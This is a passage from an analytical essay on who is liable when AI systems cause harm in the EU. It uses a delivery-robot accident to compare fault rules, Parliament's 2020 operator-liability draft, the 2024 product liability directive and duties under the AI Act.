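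Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, recall that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, because software is usually the work of a group and often includes components that others have made. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits her work for machine learning and finds that societies are as vulnerable to losing accountability as they were then, and that more is at stake.

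The law can often handle the problem of many hands within a single company. Many countries make an employer pay for its employees' careless acts, so the pedestrian does not need to find out which engineer changed the braking threshold. Ordinary fault-based law has no equally simple solution when the people involved work for separate companies, which is the case Cobbe and colleagues discuss.

They describe how businesses now rent AI over the internet. The customer's software sends data to the provider's computers and receives a result, and the customer typically cannot inspect the model. Small customers generally get a standard contract in which the provider disclaims responsibility for what happens and reserves the right to change or withdraw the service. The provider makes few if any checks on who its customers are or what they want the service for. The delivery firm may therefore not know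 what it is running, and the model developer may not know that its model is being used in a robot.

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot identify who is involved. A company can generally identify the businesses it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those businesses deal with, but often nobody further away. The chain can also change from one use to the next. A camera service that detects a face may call a second company's service to identify the person, and the result may trigger an alert from a third company's system. It may not be fully clear who was involved until afterwards.

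Companies can change how a system behaves without altering the model. *Position is Power* (2025) examines system prompts, the standing instructions that a language model receives before a user's request. Each organisation in the chain can add its own prompt, often without the others knowing. If two companies' prompts, each harmless alone, combine to produce a biased answer, both companies may be unable to work out why.

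A very large number of organisations could be involved. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 major model providers, used software to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, and found about 9,700 organisations. Their map could show a lawyer that a robot maker buys from a particular developer, but not which model version was running when an accident happened. The map also omits private deals, which probably include many contracts with small suppliers.

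This evidence supports the objection that tracing harm to a person is costly much more than the objection that it is impossible. People labelled the photographs and wrote the prompt, but under fault-based law the victim has to find them, and the victim usually has the least information. A delivery robot is one of the easier cases, because the company's name is on the lid and the pedestrian's lawyer can start there. The rejected job applicant knows the employer's name but may not know that software was involved.

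### What logs, disclosure, traceability and identifiers can establish

The robot's logs can change the result of the €100,000 case. Suppose they show that its load was normal and its camera was working. That rules out the delivery firm and the maker. If the logs don't favour either of the remaining companies, the probabilities become 57 percent for the developer and 43 percent for the integrator. The pedestrian now wins the full sum from the developer in Ireland, though perhaps not in a country that requires near-certainty. If the logs rule out only overloading, the developer's probability rises only to 44 percent and she still gets nothing.

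The Expert Group recommended a duty of "logging by design" where records are typically essential for establishing what happened and the cost is proportionate. It favoured logs for self-driving cars, which are expensive anyway and can cause severe injuries. It opposed them for an AI-equipped doll because recording a child's conversations would do more harm than good.

A log can show which software version was running, what the sensors recorded, and whether the supervisor pressed the stop button. It may show that the model classified a pedestrian as a shadow but not why, and it cannot show whether a careful developer would have prevented the mistake. The company that keeps the log also has an interest in the outcome, as Starship did when its telemetry contradicted reports from Tallinn. The Expert Group therefore wanted logs that no interested party could manipulate.

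Logs help a victim only if the victim can see them. The Expert Group proposed that if a defendant withholds the records or never kept any, the court should presume that they would have proved the victim's point, unless the defendant shows otherwise. In its example, two self-driving cars exchange signals to settle which will enter a lane first, and then collide. If the owner of one car refuses to hand over its data, the court presumes that her car signalled the other to go ahead and then went first. If her car had never recorded the exchange, she would still have to pay, but she could recover the money from the manufacturer.

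Bertolini notes that Parliament's 2020 draft law would also have required producers to give victims and operators the information needed to establish who was responsible. The EU's revised product liability rules now contain disclosure duties and presumptions. A presumption determines who loses when evidence is missing, but it doesn't establish what happened, so the wrong company may sometimes pay. Disclosure also generally requires a defendant, so the victim must already have found somebody to sue, and that company can hand over only what it has. If the integrator never learned where the developer's training photographs came from, a court can't get that information by ordering the integrator to disclose it.

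Product traceability, which Parliament also wanted to improve, can help with that gap. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) discusses a broader version called reviewability, under which organisations record relevant information throughout the process, including the decision about what problem the algorithm should solve. For the delivery robot, the records might list the camera model, the supplier of the training data, and the date and author of every update. The pedestrian would then know all the possible defendants, but not which of them caused the accident.

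Tracing harm across companies is harder. Cobbe and colleagues think tracking the flow of data could reveal links beyond the first few steps of the chain. They are less hopeful about customer checks like those that banks perform, which would show a provider only one or two steps. Data protection law has a similar weakness. The EU's Court of Justice has confirmed that people have a right to know who received their personal data, but a company that doesn't know is allowed to name only the categories of recipients.

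Software agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using other programs, have no physical surface on which to print a company name. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of AI systems and the layers they are built on, from the computing hardware to the records of what the system did. The register would list which participant holds each layer, and the law could then make that participant liable if the layer failed. If an agent deleted a stranger's files, the victim could use an identifier linked to such a register to find out which company to contact.

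An identifier of this kind would show who registered the agent, but not necessarily who gave it instructions that day, and it would not show whether anyone was careless. The register also could not show which layer had failed. If the developer changes the confidence scale and the integrator keeps the old threshold, both layers work as their makers intended, so the pedestrian has nobody to sue under a rule that assigns liability to whoever holds the failed layer.

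## Proposals to make an operator liable without tracing the cause

If the law made whoever runs the robot pay for the injuries it causes, the pedestrian would not need to know which layer failed. Many European countries already have this rule for cars. In its 2020 resolution, the European Parliament compared the operator of an AI system to a car owner, because both control something that puts other people at risk. Another of its reasons for holding the operator liable was that the operator will often be the first party a victim can see. A passer-by normally has no contract with the operator, so without a special rule she can bring only a fault-based claim.

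Parliament set out its rule in the draft regulation annexed to the resolution. The Commission did not take it up and focused on producers' liability instead. When Bertolini wrote his 2025 study, the draft was still the only legislative text he could find that took this approach.

### Who counts as an operator

In the delivery-robot example, the delivery firm is the frontend operator, and the most likely backend operator is the integrator, which keeps sending the robot new software. The model developer would also be a backend operator if it kept supplying data and essential support. A maker that had no further involvement after selling the robot would be neither kind of operator.

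The draft defines control as any action by an operator that influences how the system runs, and therefore how much risk it poses to other people. Choosing the delivery hours would count as control, and nobody would have to show that the operator could have stopped the robot at the crossing.

A backend operator that also counted as a producer would fall under product liability law instead, and the pedestrian would then have to prove a defect. This probably would not have affected the integrator in 2020, because most EU countries did not regard software as a product (Li, Faure and Havu, *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, 2022). Still, Zech notes in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability for the operation* that the draft makes operators responsible without conclusively settling what manufacturers owe.

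### Strict liability for listed systems, presumed fault for the rest

Parliament wanted strict liability for high-risk systems, meaning those with a significant potential to harm people at random and beyond what anyone could reasonably expect. An exhaustive list would name these systems, and the Commission would review it at least every six months. Parliament left the list blank, so it is unclear whether a delivery robot would have been on it. The robot moves among strangers in public, which favours including it, but it is small and slow. Li and colleagues note that the law has traditionally kept the high-risk category very small, for things like nuclear power plants and dangerous chemicals.

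If the robot were on the list, its operators would have to pay for any harm its operation caused. They could not escape liability by proving they had been careful or by arguing that the robot had acted autonomously. The main defence would be force majeure, an extraordinary outside event such as an earthquake. A victim's own carelessness could also reduce the payment, or remove it if she alone was to blame. She would have 30 years to sue for a bodily injury.

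The draft caps compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or serious economic loss. Each cap limits the total paid to everyone harmed by the same operation of the system. If a collision like the one in Tallinn cost nine bus passengers €300,000 each, their losses would total €2.7 million, and the €2 million cap would reduce each passenger's compensation to about €222,000.

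For systems not on the list, the draft presumes that the operator was at fault. The operator can rebut this by showing either that somebody activated the system without its knowledge, despite all reasonable precautions, or that it chose a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates. Here too, the operator cannot escape liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

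This presumption would change the result for the pedestrian with €100,000 in losses and four possible careless causes. Under ordinary fault rules in Ireland she recovered nothing, because no single cause was more than 50 percent likely. Under the presumption, the delivery firm would have to prove that its overloading of the robot did not cause the accident. It can't, so it would have to pay. But if the firm had loaded the robot correctly and installed every update, including the developer's faulty one, installing that update would help it show that it had been careful, even if the update caused the accident. If the integrator could also show that it had been careful, the pedestrian would have no claim against either operator and would again have to look for a defect.

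Parliament made an exception for cases where a hacker or someone else interferes with a system. If that person is untraceable or has no money, the operator must pay, even for a system that is not on the list. The delivery firm would therefore owe the pedestrian compensation even if everyone agreed that an untraceable stranger was steering the robot when it hit her. Legislators write rules like these to ensure that someone pays. The rules are not evidence that a human was in control, and in the hacking case the only human in control was the untraceable hacker.

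### Collecting the €100,000

Parliament's proposal would make all the operators of a system jointly and severally liable, so the victim could claim the whole sum from any one of them. The operator that paid could then seek recourse, which means demanding contributions from the others in proportion to how much control each had over the risk.

Suppose a court finds that the integrator had 70 percent of the control and the delivery firm 30 percent. The pedestrian claims €100,000 from the delivery firm, whose name is on the lid, and the delivery firm recovers €70,000 from the integrator. The table leaves out insurance.

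| Who can pay | Pedestrian receives | Delivery firm bears | Integrator bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies | €100,000 | €30,000 | €70,000 |
| Only the delivery firm | €100,000 | €100,000 | €0 |
| Only the integrator | €100,000 | €0 | €100,000 |
| Neither | €0 | €0 | €0 |

The operators bear the risk that one of them cannot pay, which the pedestrian bore when the law split damages by probability. The delivery firm must also pay the full €100,000 before it can seek a contribution from the other operators, because the draft allows recourse only after the victim has been paid in full. That could be difficult for a firm that leases its robots and has an overdraft.

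An operator's share of control may differ from the chance that it caused the accident, which was only 30 percent for the integrator and 10 percent for the delivery firm. Over a hundred such accidents, the firm's overloading would cause about €1 million of the €10 million in damage, but the firm would bear €3 million, or all €10 million if the integrator were insolvent. The developer's updates would cause about €4 million of the damage, but if the developer is not an operator, the injured pedestrians could not claim any of it from the developer under these rules.

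The delivery firm could try to recover that money under its contracts, or sue the producer of a defective system under product liability law. Either way, it would have to investigate the robot's software, as the pedestrian would have under a fault rule. The draft therefore moves the work of tracing the cause to companies that have more money, more information and more accidents to compare. If they cannot trace it either, the operators bear the loss.

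The draft also has no formula for measuring control. It refers to the operator's "level of influence" over the risk, but a court would have to decide how much influence a weekly software update gives compared with choosing the route. The pedestrian would already have been compensated, even if the companies argued about this for years.

### Bertolini's single operator

Bertolini supports strict liability but thinks Parliament's definition of an operator is too broad. For an automated car, it might cover the manufacturer, the mechanic, the network provider and the company behind a connected road system. He doubts that making them liable together would help a victim who doesn't know what went wrong, and he uses the example of the driver with a bionic prosthesis to explain why.

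The objection depends on what makes an operator liable. If being an operator is enough, every operator needs insurance against every accident involving the system, including accidents it could not have influenced. Users would end up paying for several policies that cover the same injury. If a company is liable only when the risk it controlled led to the accident, the technician who serviced the prosthesis owes nothing when the maintenance was irrelevant. But the dead driver's family would then have to sue everyone who might be liable to be sure of including the right defendant.

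Bertolini thinks the draft fits the narrower reading better, because it defines an operator as someone with control over "a risk", which implies that there are several. But Article 4 makes the operator of a listed system liable for any harm the system causes, and Article 11 makes all its operators liable together, regardless of whose risk led to the harm. Those articles support the broader reading, under which the victim is protected and the problem is duplicated insurance.

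Even with more insurance, the driver with the prosthesis might also not be compensated. The draft provides compensation only to people who are not operators of the system that harmed them, and he may have been a frontend operator himself because he controlled the limb and benefited from it.

Bertolini would instead have the victim claim from a single operator, the party best placed to reduce the risk and manage the cost of any remaining harm. In practice, this would be whichever business using the AI system to provide a product or service dealt with the victim last. Similarly, EU sales law makes a shop answer to its customer for faulty goods and lets the shop then claim from its supplier. A delivery firm that had paid for fifty similar accidents could combine its claims in one lawsuit against the manufacturer, which would be worthwhile for the firm even though no single victim could afford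 to sue.

Bertolini would also accept two liable parties, and prefers this version because it matches the AI Act, the EU's main law on the safety of AI systems. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses a system under its authority in a professional activity. Each would be strictly liable for its own activity. He expects no confusion between them, because a court need only ask whether the victim was using a product sold under the provider's name or a business was using the system at the time.

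That test works for the pedestrian, who would claim from the delivery firm. It works less well for the Tallinn collision, where one company's name was associated with the robot but another company operated it. Bertolini suggests that joint and several liability could give victims extra protection here. This is surprising given his criticism of it, although insurance would be duplicated less with only two parties.

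He also overstates how much a single-operator rule would simplify when he says it would avoid any need for complex assessments of causation. The rule would remove the question of which component failed, but the driver's family would still have to show that the prosthesis played a part in the crash, since an ordinary driving mistake would not be harm caused by an AI system. The pedestrian could show causation more easily because the robot plainly hit her.

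### Four options, and the one that prevailed

Bertolini wrote the study while the Commission was considering whether to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove causation under national fault rules. He compared four options:

1. Withdraw the proposal and leave the matter to national law. He expected countries to adopt conflicting rules that would later be hard to reconcile.
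2. Adopt the proposal unchanged. He thought this even worse, because the directive would achieve little and its existence would discourage lawmakers from passing anything better.
3. Turn it into a rule of presumed fault for high-risk systems, modelled on the part of Parliament's draft that deals with systems not on the list. He considered this an acceptable compromise.
4. Turn it into strict liability for high-risk systems, with full recourse against other companies. This was his preference.

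The Commission withdrew the directive, which leaves businesses and consumers with fragmented liability rules across 27 countries, as Mozilla noted in April 2025. Bertolini expected the same result in his study that July. But he would not have wanted Parliament's draft copied in full, because he opposed any separate rule for systems that are not high-risk. He thought that category was too broad, since it would include even a smart toothbrush.

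### Whether operator liability makes accidents less likely

Economists judge liability rules mainly by how they affect people's behavior before an accident. Li and colleagues distinguish how carefully a company acts from how much of an activity it does. Either a fault rule or a strict rule can make a company careful, but only a strict rule also gives it a reason to cut back on an activity that remains dangerous when everyone is careful.

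For example, suppose that one more delivery robot would earn the firm €1,500 a year and, even with every reasonable precaution, would cause €2,000 a year in injuries on average. A careful firm would deploy the robot under a fault rule, because it would pay for none of the injuries, but not under strict liability, because it would pay for all of them. Keeping the robot out of use is the better result if nobody else gains from it. But if customers also gain €1,000 a year in convenience beyond what they pay, the total benefit is €2,500, and strict liability prevents a use that does more good than harm. Li and colleagues worry about this second possibility, so they would apply strict liability to frontend operators only when the system could cause severe harm and the operator has substantial control over it.

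Li and colleagues would treat backend operators more strictly than Parliament did. They would make these companies strictly liable whether or not the system is high-risk, because a failure in an essential data or software service can bring down the whole system. Making the frontend operator pay may achieve little when the system is highly automated and leaves that operator few decisions. Bertolini, by contrast, would start with the business nearest to the victim.

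Li and colleagues also reject the search for one appropriate party, because everyone who can influence the risk should have a reason to reduce it. The delivery firm's control of the route does not make the integrator's testing less important. Recourse partly gives the integrator a reason to test, because it knows that it will have to contribute, but it contributes only its share. If an extra €80,000 test would prevent one €100,000 accident, society gains from the test, but an integrator with a 70 percent share saves only €70,000 and skips it. The delivery firm would save the other €30,000, so the two companies could agree to split the cost. That depends on the delivery firm knowing that the test exists, and companies that supply AI systems often know very different things about them.

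*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, by De Chiara, Manna and Singh, uses a theoretical model of AI systems that produce false output. It finds that making operators liable can be desirable only if this leads them to monitor the system, and that the best rule may change as the technology develops. Liability reduces harm if the delivery firm responds by hiring more supervisors who can prevent accidents, but if the firm only raises its prices, making it pay can be justified only as a way to compensate the people harmed.

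Wu argues in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* that calling an activity high-risk does not alone justify strict liability. Wu would keep fault as the general rule and help victims by requiring transparency and disclosure of evidence. This avoids making a careful company pay for an accident it could not prevent. However, disclosure cannot produce information that nobody recorded, and a victim who was also careful may then have to bear the loss.

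Bertolini answers the worry that strict liability discourages innovation by arguing that companies can plan for a predictable cost. Under national fault rules, a delivery firm may face a different result in each country where it operates. Under a clear strict rule, it knows in advance that it will pay, and customers may be more willing to try new products if they expect compensation when something goes wrong. His argument is strongest against uncertain rules. It doesn't show that a company would prefer a certain €100,000 bill to a fault rule under which it usually pays nothing.

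### Whether insurers can cover the risk

Parliament would have required the operators of listed systems to buy liability insurance, with the frontend operator insuring the system's operation and the backend operator insuring its services. Compulsory insurance protects the pedestrian when neither company has money. It can also cost each customer little. A firm that makes a million deliveries a year and causes two accidents costing €100,000 each can cover the compensation by charging 20 cents more per delivery, plus the insurer's costs and profit. Bertolini notes that a company can pass on less of this cost if its customers would go elsewhere.

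In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue considers the remaining risk of physical harm from AI insurable, and thinks that under the right conditions strict liability would encourage safer designs more than a fault rule would. Logue proposes an American scheme modelled on workers' compensation, in which an agency rather than a court would award fixed benefits.

However, insurers price policies from past claims, and new kinds of AI systems have few. Parliament acknowledged this and feared that leaving insurance to the market would produce uniform policies at disproportionate prices, with operators choosing the cheapest. It wanted the Commission to work with insurers on better policies. Li and colleagues consider it an open question whether compulsory insurance is justified for risks this new.

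The caps would make an insurer's largest possible payment easier to predict. Bertolini opposes them, arguing that €2 million may be far too much for a smart-home device and far too little for a driverless car that injures several people. The caps would also give an insurer limited protection against many accidents with the same cause, because they apply to each operation of a system separately. Logue's argument assumes that accidents happen independently, but a faulty update could make a thousand robots ignore red lights on the same evening.

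The European Parliament rejected a publicly funded EU scheme to fill gaps in insurance, but suggested that member states set up temporary compensation funds for exceptional cases. Examples include a mass accident whose costs far exceed the caps, or harm from a system that is uninsured because nobody has yet classified it as high-risk.

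## Who is liable under the EU law in force

A pedestrian injured by a delivery robot in the EU has two main routes to compensation, because the rules for operators that Parliament proposed in 2020 never became law. She can sue someone for carelessness under national law, or she can sue the companies behind a defective product under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). Under the directive, she must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless.

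The directive replaces the one from 1985. It entered into force on 8 December 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that it covers only products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. For several years, two identical robots could therefore fall under different laws, and a person injured by one would have to find out when it was placed on the market or put into service.

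An update, or a system's own continued learning, can change a product enough that it legally counts as new from that moment. Unless safety legislation sets another test, the change must both go beyond what the manufacturer foresaw in its first risk assessment and alter or increase the danger. A major update in 2027 might bring a robot from 2025 under the new directive, but a routine bug fix would not.

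### Which company has to pay

Under the new directive, software is a product whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud. Any provider of an AI system under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer. An online service that a product needs in order to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, is a component if the manufacturer controls it.

The directive sets out which companies are liable and when a victim can turn to the next one.

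| Company | When it is liable | In the delivery-robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its product was defective | Robot maker |
| Component manufacturer | Its component made the product defective | Model developer, software integrator |
| Importer and authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | Whoever brought the robot into the EU, and the maker's agent there |
| Fulfilment service provider | The manufacturer is outside the EU, and no importer or representative is inside it | A warehouse that stores and ships the robots |
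| Distributor | The victim can't identify any of the above in the EU, and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request | The dealer, and probably the owner who leases the robot out |
| Online platform | As for a distributor, if a consumer would think the platform itself was the supplier | A marketplace that sold the robot |

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it back on the market, also counts as a manufacturer.

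The rule for distributors neatly solves one of the tracing problems, because a seller only needs to know who supplied it. A seller that can't name its supplier has to pay. If it does name the supplier, the pedestrian can ask that supplier the same question.

The delivery firm, the company she is most likely to know about, is not in the table because it uses the robot without making or selling it. It might still be liable because its name is on the lid. A company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on a product is liable as one, and a court would have to decide whether a grocery logo does this. Most passers-by would probably take the logo for the name of the delivery service. The remote supervisor is not in the table either.

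The directive's rule on components helps the pedestrian most. In the €100,000 case, no single company passed Ireland's 50 percent threshold. Under the directive, the robot maker is responsible for every component within its control, including updates it authorised another company to supply. If it authorised both the developer's update (40 percent) and the integrator's change to the brakes (30 percent), and chose the camera itself (20 percent), there is a 90 percent chance that the cause was something the maker is responsible for. The pedestrian can win the full €100,000 without learning which of the three was the cause, provided that each would have made the robot defective. The maker can then claim against the other companies.

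The directive also resolves the case of the changed confidence scale, because a robot that no longer brakes for some pedestrians can be defective as a whole even if each part works as its supplier intended.

But this result depends on the maker's control, which could depend on contracts that the pedestrian has never seen. If the delivery firm had hired the integrator without the maker's consent, the probability that the harm came from something the maker is liable for would be 60 percent. That is enough in Ireland but perhaps not in a country that requires near certainty. If the firm had also added the vision model without the maker's consent, only the camera's 20 percent would remain, and the claim against the maker would fail.

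### Proving a defect

If the pedestrian presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form.

The court must also presume a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or the product obviously malfunctions. The European Parliament and Council give a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use as an example of an obvious malfunction. A robot that drives onto a crossing against a red light might also qualify. A product that lacks legally required logging equipment counts as breaking a safety rule, so a company gains less by keeping no records.

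Another presumption applies in technically complex cases. If the pedestrian still faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link after disclosure, she only has to show that the one she can't prove is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

This should help most in countries where courts usually demand a high degree of probability. In Ireland, where the usual standard is already lower, it may add little unless courts read "likely", which the directive doesn't define, as a probability below 50 percent.

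Bertolini sees this vagueness as a serious flaw. A generous court could presume both the defect and the causal link, leaving the victim to prove little more than her injury, while a conservative court could reject the same claim on the same facts. Victims then can't tell whether a lawsuit is worth the risk, and companies don't know how much insurance to buy. He adds that victims have to fight in court for disclosure, and that a company can comply by handing over more documents than the victim can sort through. He thinks the presumption for breaking safety rules will matter more in theory than in practice, since engineers generally follow the standards that apply to their products.

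His complaint about unpredictability is plausible, but no court has yet had the chance to apply the new presumptions to a product they cover. Appeal court rulings, which member states must publish, may narrow the range of outcomes. His complaint about the cost of suing is stronger, because the compensation for an injury such as a broken wrist rarely justifies paying for two expert witnesses and a dispute over trade secrets.

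### Learning, updates and defects nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. AI companies could have used this defence to blame whatever the system learned later, but it isn't available for defects that come from software, updates or a connected service within the manufacturer's control. It also isn't available when the defect is the lack of an update needed for safety, though a manufacturer isn't responsible if it supplied the update and the owner never installed it.

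A court assessing the robot's safety must also consider its ability to keep learning. The European Parliament and Council explain that a company that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The company therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that the product learned the behaviour on its own. For products, this answers the question Parliament left open in 2017 about skills a robot taught itself.

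A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, whether or not it sends any. A company that abandons its robots but could still update them can therefore still be liable, unlike under Parliament's 2020 draft. The right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

Manufacturers can still avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was in their control did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a company can't defend itself by showing that its own engineers missed the relevant research.

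How far this defence protects an AI company depends on how broadly a court describes the defect. If researchers already knew that vision models confuse illuminated signs with traffic signals, the robot maker could have discovered that weakness, even though it couldn't have predicted a failure on that crossing, at that hour, beside that advertisement. A court that treats the defect as the specific failure will excuse far more companies than one that treats it as the general weakness. The broader description seems better, since manufacturers test for kinds of failure and aren't expected to foresee individual accidents. Member states can also remove the defence, by keeping existing national rules or by introducing new ones for specific kinds of product.

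### Victims with nobody to sue under the directive

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Asking users for personal data can make the supply commercial, unless the data serve only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a company builds exempt software into a product it sells, the company is liable for it, so the pedestrian could still claim. The exception matters when no business supplies the product, as when a student fits a free navigation model to a homemade robot and the robot injures a neighbour. Neither the volunteers who wrote the model nor the student is liable under the directive, and the neighbour would have to prove that one of them was careless.

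Some kinds of loss are also outside the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the destruction of data. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not create a claim by themselves. A job applicant whom hiring software wrongly ranks last therefore can't claim under the directive, and neither can investors who lose money to a trading algorithm. If an AI agent deletes someone's files, the owner can claim for family photographs but not for a client list. Photographs used partly for work are excluded too, although damage to a laptop used partly for work is covered. Companies can't claim at all, because only natural persons have a right to compensation.

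The third gap is harm without a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose delivery robots hit one pedestrian a year in a city where bicycle couriers making the same deliveries would have hit five. If the public is entitled to expect robots to be safer than couriers overall, these robots meet the standard, and the injured pedestrian may get nothing. If the public is entitled to expect a robot to stop whenever a careful courier would have, the robot that hit her was defective. The directive does not settle which comparison a court should make.

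Bertolini argues that this kind of assessment shows the directive does not impose truly strict liability, because comparing a product with what people may expect resembles comparing a person's conduct with what a careful person would have done. He adds that a defect means a lack of safety, not poor performance. An MRI scanner that short-circuits and burns a patient is unsafe, whereas diagnostic software that overlooks a tumour has performed badly.

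The second half of that argument goes too far. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, a court must take into account its failure to do so. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a smoke alarm, and software sold to detect tumours is more like a smoke alarm than Bertolini allows. He is right that the wording leaves this to individual judges. He also complains that an owner can't recover the value of the defective product itself. This matters a great deal to someone whose expensive autonomous machine destroys itself, but it doesn't affect the claim of an injured pedestrian.

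A victim can also have a valid claim against companies that no longer exist. Article 8(5) addresses this, but it only allows member states to use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones, preferably without public revenue. It gives the victim no right to payment. It also covers only damage from defective products, so even a country that creates a fund on this basis need not compensate people injured by a robot that was not defective. The directive doesn't require manufacturers to buy insurance either. It is more favourable to victims than Parliament's 2020 draft in one respect, because neither a contract nor national law may cap what a company owes them.

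### What the AI Act adds for a victim

The AI Act assigns duties before any accident happens. Providers of high-risk systems must, for example, document and test them and design them for human oversight, and deployers have their own duties. Under the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, another company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

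An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could become a provider in the last way. The chatbot's developer would then stop being the provider of that system, but would have to give the employer technical documentation, warn it about known limitations and failure modes, and allow it targeted access for testing. But the developer doesn't have to cooperate or hand over the documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

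The exception is fair to a developer that did not want its chatbot used in recruitment, but it can leave the employer with all of a provider's duties and little of the information it needs to fulfil them. The employer would be legally responsible, but it might be unable to explain to the rejected applicant what went wrong.

Providers also need written agreements that set out what information and help they will get from the companies that supply their models, tools and components. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. The think tank CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) cautions that real value chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act suggest.

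Article 22 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before making a high-risk system available there. According to the European Commission's *Article 22*, the representative keeps the documents for ten years and gives authorities the logs that the provider controls, and authorities can send it their demands instead of sending them to the provider. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the authorities why, which may leave the provider without an EU contact when one is most needed.

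According to Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, a company that fails to appoint a representative can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and authorities can restrict or prohibit its system. None of the fine goes towards the pedestrian's treatment, so she still needs a claim under product liability or national law to get compensation.

The AI Act can help her with that claim, because a court will presume a defect if a safety requirement meant to prevent her kind of injury was breached. She can also sue the manufacturer's authorised representative under the product directive, though the directive doesn't settle whether a representative who has resigned remains liable for robots already on the street.

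Neither form of help is fully available yet. Article 22 will apply to some high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to the rest from 2 August 2028, according to *Article 22* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Until the high-risk rules apply, someone injured by a product from 2027 would have to find a breach of another safety law.

### Naming responsible people inside a company

The laws above mostly make the company responsible without specifying who inside it is. One exception concerns the most capable general-purpose models, which carry what the AI Act calls systemic risks, such as major accidents or loss of control over a model. Providers of these models can choose to sign a code of practice, under which they agree to decide who inside the company is responsible for those risks.

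The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets this part of the code and offers a checklist. A provider must assign four responsibilities:

- risk oversight, which means supervising how the company handles risk;
- risk ownership, which means managing the risks themselves;
- support and monitoring, which means helping and watching the people who manage them;
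- assurance, which means checking whether the arrangements work.

The provider has to describe this division of responsibilities in its safety framework and give the people who hold them enough staff, money, computing power and information. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that the responsibilities must cover all levels of the organisation. After a serious incident, the provider must also send an account of the chain of events and a root cause analysis to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models.

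This is a sensible response to the problem of many hands, because someone accepts responsibility for a risk before it leads to harm. Separating ownership from assurance also means that managers don't assess their own work. But being responsible for managing a risk doesn't make its owner personally liable to a victim or prove that she deserves blame. She may have asked for a delay and been overruled. The report on the root cause goes to the AI Office, not to the person who was harmed.

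The code's legal force is also limited. Providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but following it creates no legal presumption of compliance (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that providers still don't have to identify some of their most important choices as choices, including what they count as "safe" and when they stop testing. Even if an organisation chart shows who is responsible for a risk, it may not show who decided that the risk was small enough.

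### The withdrawn directive and the dispute over reviving it

The Commission had planned two liability laws for AI, the revised product directive and the AI Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, was meant to make fault-based claims easier to prove. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Many members of Parliament criticised the decision (Agence Europe, *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes*).

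The withdrawal matters most for the losses that the product directive excludes. The rejected job applicant and the investors must rely on other law, which is often fault-based, and the withdrawn directive would have helped with fault-based claims. Bertolini doubted that it would have helped much, because claimants would have had to prove so much to get a presumption, which the defendant could still rebut. He was more concerned that the product directive, which was designed for rare cases, would now be Europe's main protection against harm from AI.

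A company can be liable for what its chatbot says. Sergey Lagodinsky, the Green member who had worked on the 2020 resolution, was wrong to claim in January 2026 that "no one is legally responsible" for it. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible, and the user ends up in hospital. If the company knew that its chatbot misidentified mushrooms and did nothing, the user can argue under national law that the company was careless. The product directive expressly preserves such claims.

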